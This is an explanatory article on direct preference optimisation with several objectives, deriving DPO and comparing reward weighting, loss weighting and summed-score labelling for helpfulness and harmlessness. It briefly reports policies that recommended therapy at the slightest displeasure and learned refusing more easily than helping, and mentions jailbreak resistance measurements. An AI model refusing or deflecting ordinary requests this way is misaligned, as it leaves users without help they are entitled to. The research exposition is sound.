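# Weighted-sum and joint multi-objective optimisation in direct preference optimisation

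## Preference training, the base model and trade-offs between objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then uses reinforcement learning to increase those scores. Both methods keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the base model, and penalise the trained model for moving away from it.

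This recipe uses a single measure of "better", but developers usually have several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and these can conflict. Weighted-sum scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight, adds them up and trains on the total. Joint optimisation instead keeps the objectives separate and chooses each update by its effect on all of them. Both build on the mathematics of single-objective DPO, so that comes first.

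### Preference pairs and rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt x and two answers to it, the better one y_w and the worse one y_l. To learn from such pairs a developer needs some assumption about where the labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the annotator prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability

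P(y_1 over y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

The assumption holds up reasonably well where people have checked it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained preference models (networks that score answers) and compared their scores with new human labels. When the models were trained only on helpfulness comparisons, their accuracy at each gap between two answers' scores closely followed the logistic curve. The fit was slightly worse for models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons,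 which were a little under-confident.

### The penalty for leaving the base model

The policy, written π(y|x), is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The base model is π_ref. RLHF and DPO share one objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy produces. The second is a cost: the KL divergence between the two distributions, times a coefficient β that the developer sets. For a given prompt,

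KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

which is the average log-ratio between the new and the old probability, taken over the answers that the trained model now gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training shifts these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is then 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats. Shifting them to 1 and 0 would raise it to ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But if the base model had given the favoured answer a probability of only 0.01, raising that to 1 would produce a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Making a rare answer common therefore adds much more KL divergence than favouring an answer to which the base model already gave a substantial probability. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and each adds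 to the divergence, so the totals are larger; in the RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues they typically stayed below 100.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves too far from such text can get high scores for bad answers. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy tends to put all its probability on one high-scoring answer. The strength of the penalty, β, varies widely. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Bai and colleagues, whose rewards use the same logistic scale, used 0.001 and suspected that the term might be unnecessary. Knowing that a developer used a KL penalty is therefore of little use without the value of β.

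### The best policy for a given reward

The shared objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

Σ_y π(y) · [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, which becomes log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))). The new denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and define

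π_r(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z, where Z does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r, which multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

In the two-answer example, if the first answer has a reward of 1, the second has a reward of 0, and β = 1, the base probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.5e and 0.5, which rescale to 0.731 and 0.269. That policy has an expected reward of 0.731 and a KL penalty of 0.111, for a net of 0.620. The 0.8/0.2 policy has a higher expected reward but a net of only 0.607. The net is 0.5 for the base model and 0.307 for a policy that always gives the first answer. With β = 0.1, the same rewards would raise the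 first answer's probability above 99.99%. The formula also keeps an answer at zero probability if the base model gives it zero probability, however high its reward.

The derivation lets π be any distribution at all. A real network has finite capacity and finite data, and only approximates the solution.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π_r is hard to use directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

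r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is the margin, β times how much more the trained model favours y_w over y_l than the base model does:

m = β · [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))].

Under the model, σ(m) is the probability of the label that the annotator gave. Fitting the policy by maximum likelihood means minimising the average of −log σ(m) over the dataset, which is the DPO loss. Training uses four log-probabilities for each pair and needs no reward model or sampling.

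In an example with β = 0.1, the base model gives the better answer a log-probability of −42 and the worse one −38, which makes the worse answer about 55 times as likely. At the start of training the margin is zero and the loss is 0.693, as for every pair, whichever answer is more likely under the base model. After some training the log-probabilities are −40 and −41. The better answer has gained 2 and the worse one has lost 3, so the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is −ln σ(0.5) = −ln 0.622 = 0.474. For a given base model and β, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. Values of −43 and −44 would therefore give the same loss, even though the better answer would be less likely than it was before training.

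Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, scaled by β · σ(−m). Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, and pairs with a large positive margin m get very little. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor could make the model degenerate.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the KL constraint enters the loss implicitly, through the base model's probabilities inside the margin. The loss has no KL divergence term, so a developer who wants to know how far the model has moved from the base model has to measure that separately.

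DPO performed well in its original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. When writing positive film reviews, it reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence across a sweep of 22 runs, ahead of PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. A third experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues but measured only helpfulness, again with GPT-4 as judge, so a model could have won the comparison while becoming more harmful.

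### Several objectives at once

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the standard example of conflicting objectives. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the conflict with two answers to a user who asks how to become a serial killer. The more harmless answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the more helpful one is well organised and does what the user asked.

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained preference models on different mixtures of them, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A model trained on one objective alone did significantly worse than chance on the other. Models trained on mixtures learned both, and larger models handled uneven mixtures better. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with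 52 billion. The imbalance also affected the policies, which write the answers that preference models score. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and noted that refusing is much easier to learn than helping.

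When each pair has a single label, the annotator has to settle the trade-off between the two objectives before training starts. The dataset records which answer the annotator preferred, but not which objective decided the choice or how much worse the preferred answer was on the other. Two pairs can therefore have the same label for opposite reasons, and choosing different weights later cannot distinguish them.

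Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, add that the make-up of the annotator pool then sets the weights unintentionally. If most annotators favour helpfulness, training will give it more weight. Single overall labels also seem to be noisier than separate ones. Dai and colleagues found that annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when judging each separately, but 61.65% of the time when giving one overall preference. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same answers, and the model trained on separate labels did better on both objectives. That comparison also changed the training algorithm from ordinary RLHF to a version with a safety constraint, so the labels may explain only part of the improvement.

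### Dominance and the Pareto front

With separate labels, each objective i has its own reward r_i, and together these form a reward vector (r_1, …, r_n). A policy's outcome is the list of its average rewards on each objective. Two policies cannot always be ranked, because each may score higher on a different objective. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, give the standard definitions, stated here for scores where higher is better. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal, and the outcomes of all such policies make up the Pareto front.

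The table gives invented scores for five models, along with two weighted sums of those scores. The last column weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Model D dominates the base model, and A dominates both. Nothing dominates A, B or C, so they form the front among these five models. A has the highest weighted sum under equal weights. B has the highest under the second set of weights, but its harmlessness is below the base model's because training has collapsed onto one metric. B is still Pareto optimal, since no other model is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that every objective stays at or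 above its starting level, so a developer who needs this has to require it separately.

### Weighted sums and joint optimisation

A weighted sum turns the list back into one number. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the problem as

maximise E[w_1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_n · r_n(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with weights that sum to one. For fixed weights this is the single-reward problem again, and the derivation above applies with the weighted reward in place of r. A different trade-off needs different weights and, normally, another training run; Zhou and colleagues train a series of models in this way with a variant of DPO called MODPO. The developer can also apply the weights one step later, to a separate DPO loss for each objective. Reward weighting and loss weighting are different procedures, and the same weights need not lead to the same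 model.

A weighted sum can improve while one objective gets worse, and the total does not show which one. If a training step lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.03 and raises the harmlessness loss by 0.01, then with weights of 0.5 each the total falls by 0.01, and the step counts as progress. This is called gradient conflict, and when it occurs, a joint method looks for a different step, ideally one that lowers both losses.

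In practice, loss weighting and joint optimisation share most of their steps. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compute a DPO loss and gradient for each objective, multiply each gradient by a coefficient and add the results. Loss weighting does this with coefficients fixed in advance, while their joint method recomputes the coefficients at every step from the current gradients and losses. Joint optimisation can also keep the developer's weights. The method in Chen, Li and colleagues' *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) starts from the weighted gradient and corrects it where objectives conflict. They prove that any point to which the method converges is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. The correction therefore changes the path training takes, and possibly which stationary point it reaches, but training still targets the weighted loss. *Objective-Conditioned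 Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies the same correction with equal weights, and also chooses which pair to label next and for which objective.

Joint methods can also reach a point where no small step reliably improves every objective. Chen, Li and colleagues call a model Pareto critical when, to a first approximation, no direction of change lowers every loss at once. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto critical, but the reverse does not hold because DPO losses on a neural network are not convex, so training can stall before reaching the Pareto front. At a Pareto critical point, someone has to decide which objective may get worse.

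## Three ways to fold several objectives into one score

A developer who has chosen weights for helpfulness and harmlessness can apply them in three ways. Reward weighting applies them to the rewards, and loss weighting applies them to the separate DPO losses. A simpler procedure, summed-score labelling, adds up each answer's weighted scores, labels the answer with the higher total as better, and runs ordinary DPO. All three are called "weighted sum", but they train towards different policies even with the same data and weights.

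A single prompt with two answers, y_1 and y_2, is enough to show this. The reward gap on objective i is Δ_i = r_i(x, y_1) − r_i(x, y_2), and an annotator who judges only objective i prefers y_1 with probability p_i = σ(Δ_i). The margin m is now that of y_1 over y_2. Each procedure's target margin is the value of m that minimises its expected loss.

For ordinary DPO with one objective, the target for m is the reward gap Δ. If annotators prefer y_1 with probability p, the expected loss is lowest when σ(m) = p, so m = log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the label. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals Δ. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) likewise describes DPO's optimum as the policy that maximises the expected log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty.

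### Labelling pairs by their total score

Vári-Kakas and colleagues use summed-score labelling as a baseline. Their dataset, UltraFeedback, has four answers to each of 64,000 prompts, and each answer is scored from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The baseline gives the four scores equal weight. It needs no new code and takes no more compute than a single-objective run.

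The labels don't record the individual scores or the gap between the totals. Suppose one answer scores 5, 5, 5 and, for truthfulness, 1, for a total of 16, and another scores 4, 4, 4 and 3, for a total of 15. The first answer gets the "better" label, as it would if the totals were 20 and 4, and its low truthfulness score has no further effect on training. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a binary label as a target distribution with all its probability on one of the two answers. Such a label discards the strength of the preference and the possibility that the answers are about equally good.

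This changes the target margin. If the rule always labels a pair the same way, then p = 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as m rises, so a score gap of 1 and a score gap of 16 have the same infinite target. Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that DPO lacks the regularising effect of a separately trained reward model and may converge to a policy that always gives the same answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that they also claimed DPO overfits near-deterministic preferences at the expense of the KL term.

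Real training runs stop long before any margin becomes infinite. A network also shares its parameters across prompts, so similar pairs with different labels limit each other's margins. But a pair's final margin then depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the rest of the dataset, and only loosely on the pair's own score gap.

Weights also give only coarse control here, because changing them affects a pair only if it reverses the label. If y_1 is 3 points better on helpfulness and 1 point worse on harmlessness, it has the higher weighted total at any helpfulness weight above 0.25, so weights of 0.3 and 0.9 give the same label. When one answer is better on both objectives, the label never changes.

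Relabelling the data with an average reward can preserve the score gaps. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study annotators of several types, each with its own reward. They suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the dataset with the average and then running a method such as DPO. They call this consistent, meaning that with enough data it converges to the best policy for the average reward. For DPO, that requires labels that preserve the size of the gap. A developer could draw each label at random, so that y_1 wins with probability σ(average gap). At an average gap of 0.78, y_1 would win about 69% of the draws. If y_1 won every time, the target would be infinite again.

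### Weighting the rewards

Zhou and colleagues designed MODPO to reach the best policy for a weighted reward without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the single-reward solution, with the weighted reward in place of r:

w_1 · r_1(x, y) + … + w_n · r_n(x, y) = β · log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x),

where π_w is the best policy for the chosen weights. As in ordinary DPO, Z cancels in the difference between y_1 and y_2, which leaves

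m = w_1 · Δ_1 + … + w_n · Δ_n.

The target margin of reward weighting is therefore the weighted average of the reward gaps.

The gaps themselves are unknown, but for at least one objective, k, the developer has preference pairs. Solving for that objective's gap gives

Δ_k = (1/w_k) · [m − Σ_{i≠k} w_i · Δ_i].

By the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator judging objective k prefers y_1 with probability σ(Δ_k). The last step puts the right-hand side into σ and replaces the other objectives' true gaps with estimates from trained reward models, written Δ̂_i. For a pair in which y_1 has the "better" label under objective k, the MODPO loss is

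−log σ( (1/w_k) · [m − Σ_{i≠k} w_i · Δ̂_i] ).

Since m already contains β, the coefficient on the log-ratios is β/w_k. The remaining term adds the other objectives to the loss. Zhou and colleagues call this term a margin, but "offset" avoids confusion with m.

Suppose annotators prefer y_1 95% of the time for helpfulness and 20% of the time for harmlessness. The reward gaps are then 2.94 and −1.39, and with equal weights the target margin is their average, 0.78. If the developer trains on the helpfulness pairs, the offset is 0.5 × (−1.39) = −0.69. At the target margin, the argument of σ is (0.78 + 0.69)/0.5 = 2.94, and σ(2.94) = 0.95. The loss can therefore fit the helpfulness labels exactly with a margin of 0.78, where ordinary DPO would need 2.94.

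This calculation uses the true label probabilities, but a dataset usually has only one label per pair. MODPO's loss on one fixed label has no finite minimum either, so, as with ordinary DPO, finite margins depend on similar pairs having different labels.

MODPO has two stages, and its code adds two lines to a DPO implementation. For their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first ran DPO on harmlessness pairs and used the resulting model as the reward model, with reward β · log(π_harmless/π_ref). They then trained on helpfulness pairs, once for each set of weights. They also tried training the reward model on helpfulness instead, and using a conventional reward model that outputs a score. No variant was consistently better than the others.

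The other objectives can have any kind of reward, including rule-based ones. If no objective has preference pairs, the developer can label pairs by coin flip. With random labels, the expected loss is lowest when m equals the offset, which makes the argument of σ zero, so the rewards alone determine the policy.

As w_k approaches 1, the offset disappears, the coefficient returns to β, and the loss becomes ordinary DPO on objective k. As w_k approaches 0, the factor 1/w_k grows without limit. At w_k = 0.05, it can make gradients up to 20 times as large as in ordinary DPO. The same factor amplifies errors in the reward models. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, an error of 0.2 in the estimated gap shifts the argument of σ by 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.8, which would change a predicted probability of 50% to 86%. The loss is undefined at w_k = 0, but Zhou and colleagues didn't need it there because their harmlessness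 model was already the policy for a helpfulness weight of zero.

Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *COS-DPO* when they used MODPO as a baseline for language models. Training was unstable, especially when w_k was close to zero, and they attributed this to the 1/w_k factor. They also suspected that MODPO conflicted with prompt tuning, which they had added to all their baselines, so the factor may not be the only cause. With two objectives and preference pairs for both, a developer can avoid small divisors by always choosing the objective with the larger weight as k.

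Reward weighting also depends on the rewards' scales. Doubling every value of one reward has the same effect as doubling its weight. Rewards fitted to preference labels share a unit, the log-odds of a label, but a rule-based reward of +1 or −1 isn't in that unit. Even when the unit is shared, an objective with noisier labels has smaller differences between the fitted rewards of two responses, so it has less influence at the same weight.

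Shirali and colleagues give a theoretical reason for averaging rewards. Preference data don't determine each reward's absolute level, so a sensible method of combining rewards should rank answers the same way whatever levels the developer picks. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant does this. Taking the lowest of several rewards doesn't, because adding 5 to one of them can change which is lowest and so change the ranking. The theorem covers only rules that combine one answer's own rewards, so it doesn't rule out loss weighting, whose result also depends on the other answers in the comparison.

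### Weighting the losses

Loss weighting minimises w · L_1 + (1 − w) · L_2, where L_1 and L_2 are ordinary DPO losses for the two objectives. Suppose a pair has labels under both. The loss is −log σ(m) whenever a label favours y_1 and −log σ(−m) whenever it favours y_2, so the expected weighted loss is

−q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m), where q = w · p_1 + (1 − w) · p_2.

Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − q, which is zero when σ(m) = q. The target margin is therefore log(q/(1 − q)). Loss weighting averages the preference probabilities before converting the result into a margin, whereas reward weighting converts each probability into a reward gap before averaging.

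For the pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20 and equal weights, q is 0.575. The target is 0.30, compared with 0.78 under reward weighting. The table gives the targets for this pair and three others. Its summed-score column assumes that the developer labels each pair by the sign of its weighted reward gap.

| P(y_1 more helpful) | P(y_1 more harmless) | Helpfulness weight | Summed-score label | Reward-weighting target | Loss-weighting target |
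|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5 | y_1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5 | y_1 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.5 | y_1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.3 | y_1 | 0.41 | −0.25 |

When the objectives roughly agree, the two targets are close. They differ more when one preference is very strong, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Raising the helpfulness probability by 0.04, from 0.95 to 0.99, adds 1.65 to the reward gap. With two equally weighted objectives, both procedures favour the same answer. With unequal weights they can favour different ones, as in the last row, where reward weighting trains the model towards the more helpful answer and loss weighting trains it towards the more harmless one. Weights tuned for one procedure therefore don't carry over to the other.

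Loss weighting also discards information, because its target depends only on q. It treats a pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, where the objectives clearly conflict, the same as a pair with 0.575 on both, where annotators are nearly indifferent on each objective.

Loss weighting needs no reward model, offset or division by a weight, and it extends easily to longer lists of answers. Sun and colleagues build a target distribution over the candidate answers by taking a weighted average of the distributions for each objective, then train the model to match it. With two candidates, this is the calculation above. On six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, their method raised the average score of Llama 3.2-1B Instruct from 43.69% under DPO to 46.23%, and that of Qwen2 7B Instruct from 60.52% to 61.49%. These gains can't be credited to the weighting alone, because the method differs from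 DPO in using whole lists as well as mixed targets. The benchmarks also don't measure most of the objectives in the mixture.

### Pairs with directly opposed labels

Many datasets record a single hard label per objective. If y_1 has the helpfulness label and y_2 the harmlessness label, then p_1 = 1, p_2 = 0 and q is simply w, the weight on helpfulness. The target margin under loss weighting is

m = log(w / (1 − w)).

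The target margin is 1.39 at w = 0.8, zero at w = 0.5 and −1.39 at w = 0.2. When the labels conflict, the target is therefore finite instead of infinite, and the developer's weights alone determine it. How far the model moves to reach it depends on β. A margin of 1.39 multiplies the base model's odds of y_1 over y_2 by 4^(1/β), which is 16 at β = 0.5 and about a million at β = 0.1.

When two objectives favour opposite answers in a pair, equal weights keep the model's relative preference between those answers where the base model had it. The two losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), where m is the margin between the answers. Both losses are positive, and their gradients are equal and opposite only at m = 0, where training begins. The gradient of the equally weighted loss with respect to m is σ(m) − 0.5, so when training on other pairs moves the margin away from zero, this pair moves it back.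 A large number of opposed pairs can therefore hold the model near the base model on similar prompts. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two losses as exact negatives of each other, which is not quite right. If they were, equal weights would cancel them and the pair would have no influence.

Such pairs are common in some datasets. Li and colleagues found that the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted on 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. In HelpSteer, a dataset about answer quality, at least two objectives conflicted on 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five. Loss weighting with equal weights would give more than half of the BeaverTails pairs a target margin of zero.

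Reward weighting handles these pairs differently because it uses estimated reward gaps. If y_1's estimated reward is 3 higher on helpfulness and 1 lower on harmlessness, equal weights of 0.5 give a target gap of 1. Hard labels alone imply infinite gaps, so the target would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Summed-score labelling would also favour y_1 on these estimates, but two equally weighted hard labels produce a tie, so the developer must drop the pair or choose a label at random.

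Reward estimates do not fully remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues trained on equal-sized subsets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs had opposed labels. As the share rose, results got worse both for MODPO and for a method that averages the parameters of separately trained models. But lower shares generally narrowed the range of trade-offs that changing the weights could produce.

### Published analyses of mixed preferences

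Most theoretical work on this question concerns annotators who disagree, but the mathematics carries over if each type of annotator is treated as an objective and its share of the population as that objective's weight. Shirali and colleagues also conclude, as in the derivation above, that DPO on mixed labels finds the best policy for the average reward only to the extent that the average of σ(Δ_i) is close to σ of the average Δ_i.

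They also approximate the difference between the two, to leading order, as half the second derivative of σ at the average gap, times the variance of the gaps. The mismatch is therefore small when the objectives have similar gaps and tends to grow as they diverge. The approximation is rough for large gaps. For the pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.20, it gives y_1 a win rate of about 50% in mixed comparisons, while the true rate is 57.5% and the uncorrected estimate is 69%.

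According to the published analyses, the pairwise formula for loss weighting assumes that training can set each pair's margin freely. This holds with two answers per prompt, but with three, the margin between the first and third answers must equal the sum of the other two margins. The margins implied by averaged probabilities generally don't meet this constraint, in which case no policy can reach every target and training produces a compromise between them.

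In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the compromise reached by Bradley-Terry training on mixed labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here orders them by their average probability of beating another answer. They list merging data labelled for different objectives as one case of the theorem. Shirali and colleagues extend it to DPO, where the ranking concerns how much training raises each answer's probability relative to the base model. The result holds with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any set of scores.

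Borda count depends on which answers appear in the comparisons. One of Shirali and colleagues' examples has three answers and two equally common types of annotator. If the two types are recast as equally weighted objectives, the answers' rewards are 6, 1 and 4 on the first objective and 3, 9 and 4 on the second. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so reward weighting favours the second answer. DPO on the mixed labels also favours the second answer when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but it favours the first when the third makes up 4%. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. A developer who uses loss weighting therefore sets the trade-off partly by choosing which answers to compare.

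Another example scores summaries by length, using three equally weighted rewards. The first gives 4 to a long summary, 1 to a medium one and 0 to a short one. The second swaps the scores for long and short, and the third gives 1 to a medium summary and 0 to the others. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, 1.33 against 1 for medium, but DPO ranks the medium summary first because it wins more comparisons on average.

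Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify conditions under which Borda count and average reward give the same ranking. Roughly, each answer's deviations from its average reward must be independent of the other answers' and follow the same distribution. Helpfulness and harmlessness are unlikely to meet this condition on dangerous requests, where refusals regularly score well on harmlessness and badly on helpfulness. Borda count gives less weight to extreme rewards, which is a fault if those rewards reflect a rare but severe harm and an advantage if they come from an unreliable reward model.

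A case study trained models to score answers using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt (a prompt designed to get around safety training) above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% after training on helpfulness alone, 3.7% on harmlessness alone and 25.1% on the combined data. Accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons was 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% respectively. Combining the data therefore kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the resistance to jailbreaks. The comparison did not include a model that averaged two separately trained rewards, so it doesn't show that reward weighting would have done better.

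Shirali and colleagues recover the average reward from mixed labels with a direct loss that uses only the pairs on which all types of annotator agree. For the pair where the two types prefer y_1 with probabilities 0.95 and 0.20, both labels favour y_1 with probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and y_2 with probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The log-odds among agreeing labels are ln(0.19/0.04) = 1.56, and dividing by the number of objectives gives 0.78, the reward-weighting target. The loss discards the other 77% of label draws for this pair, in which the two types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss that depends on the answers only through the trained and base models' probabilities must discard disagreements. The theorem does not apply to MODPO, because its offset also uses separate reward estimates.

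They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on dialogues relabelled with three artificial preferences about length. The ranking learned by ordinary DPO agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the agreement-only loss raised this to 71.7%. They redrew labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test did not include the data loss that would occur with a fixed dataset.

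### MODPO's experiments and later comparisons

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO in 2023 on 7-billion-parameter models, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. Their safety experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails and a reproduction of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning on the same weighted reward), averaging models, weighting losses, and keeping the best of many sampled answers. They relabelled the data with two existing reward models and scored the trained models with the same two, so that they had a known standard.

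At both values of β tested, 0.1 and 0.5, MODPO's trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO was generally stronger on helpfulness and RLHF slightly stronger on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is an easy strategy to find with reinforcement learning. MODPO also beat averaged models and loss weighting at both values. With the original human labels, and with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO did better than RLHF.

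The second experiment tested long-form question answering from Wikipedia passages, combining human preferences with a reward for relevance, factuality or completeness, one at a time. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF in all three combinations at similar KL divergence, but the same reward models guided the training and scored the results. The comparison left out loss weighting because only one of the objectives had preference pairs.

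Training one language model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task, compared with 13.8 for RLHF, and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 34.0. Most of the saving comes from avoiding reinforcement learning. Loss weighting avoids it too, so the saving is not a reason to choose MODPO over loss weighting.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of MODPO's advantage over loss weighting to training in stages. MODPO learns one objective at a time, while loss weighting learns from two noisy sets of labels at once, which may hinder learning. Another possible explanation is that MODPO aims for the best policy under a weighted sum of the same rewards used to judge the models, while loss weighting generally does not. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

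Later comparisons disagree about which procedure is better. Li and colleagues found that MODPO generally outperformed loss weighting on BeaverTails and HelpSteer. Ren and colleagues found the opposite when they trained small networks to rank web pages on five objectives. Loss weighting reached a hypervolume (the volume of the region of scores that a set of models dominates) of 0.00165, against 0.00126 for MODPO, in about half the training time. Small ranking networks differ greatly from language models, but the result shows that MODPO is not always better.

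Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared summed-score labelling with equal loss weighting. They trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2b-it and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the highest-scoring ones in UltraFeedback. On helpfulness, wins minus losses were 19.1 percentage points for loss weighting, 16.9 for summed-score labelling and 17.7 for the untrained starting model. Loss weighting also scored higher than summed-score labelling on instruction following and truthfulness, but lower on honesty. The differences were small, and neither procedure improved significantly on the starting model for any of the four objectives.

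## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Adjusting the weights only helps if some choice of weights leads to the trade-off the developer wants. At least under ideal conditions, such weights exist for every Pareto-optimal trade-off a language model can make, because the model is a probability distribution over answers. They may not exist when the task is to choose a single answer from a list. Weighted sums are often criticised for missing some trade-offs. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective policies, describes them as ineffective on non-convex Pareto fronts, and *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) treats this as a fundamental limitation.

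### The classical argument

Suppose a model can answer a risky request in three ways. Answer A complies in full, B helps only with the safe part, and C refuses. Their rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness are (1, 0) for A, (0.4, 0.4) for B and (0, 1) for C. None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal as single answers.

On a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, A is at (1, 0), C is at (0, 1) and B is at (0.4, 0.4). B lies below the straight line between A and C, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). Outcomes with the same weighted sum also form a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. Maximising the sum means moving this line as far from the origin as possible while it still touches an answer. That answer is always A or C, or both at equal weights. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, A scores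 w, C scores 1 − w and B scores 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always scores higher than B.

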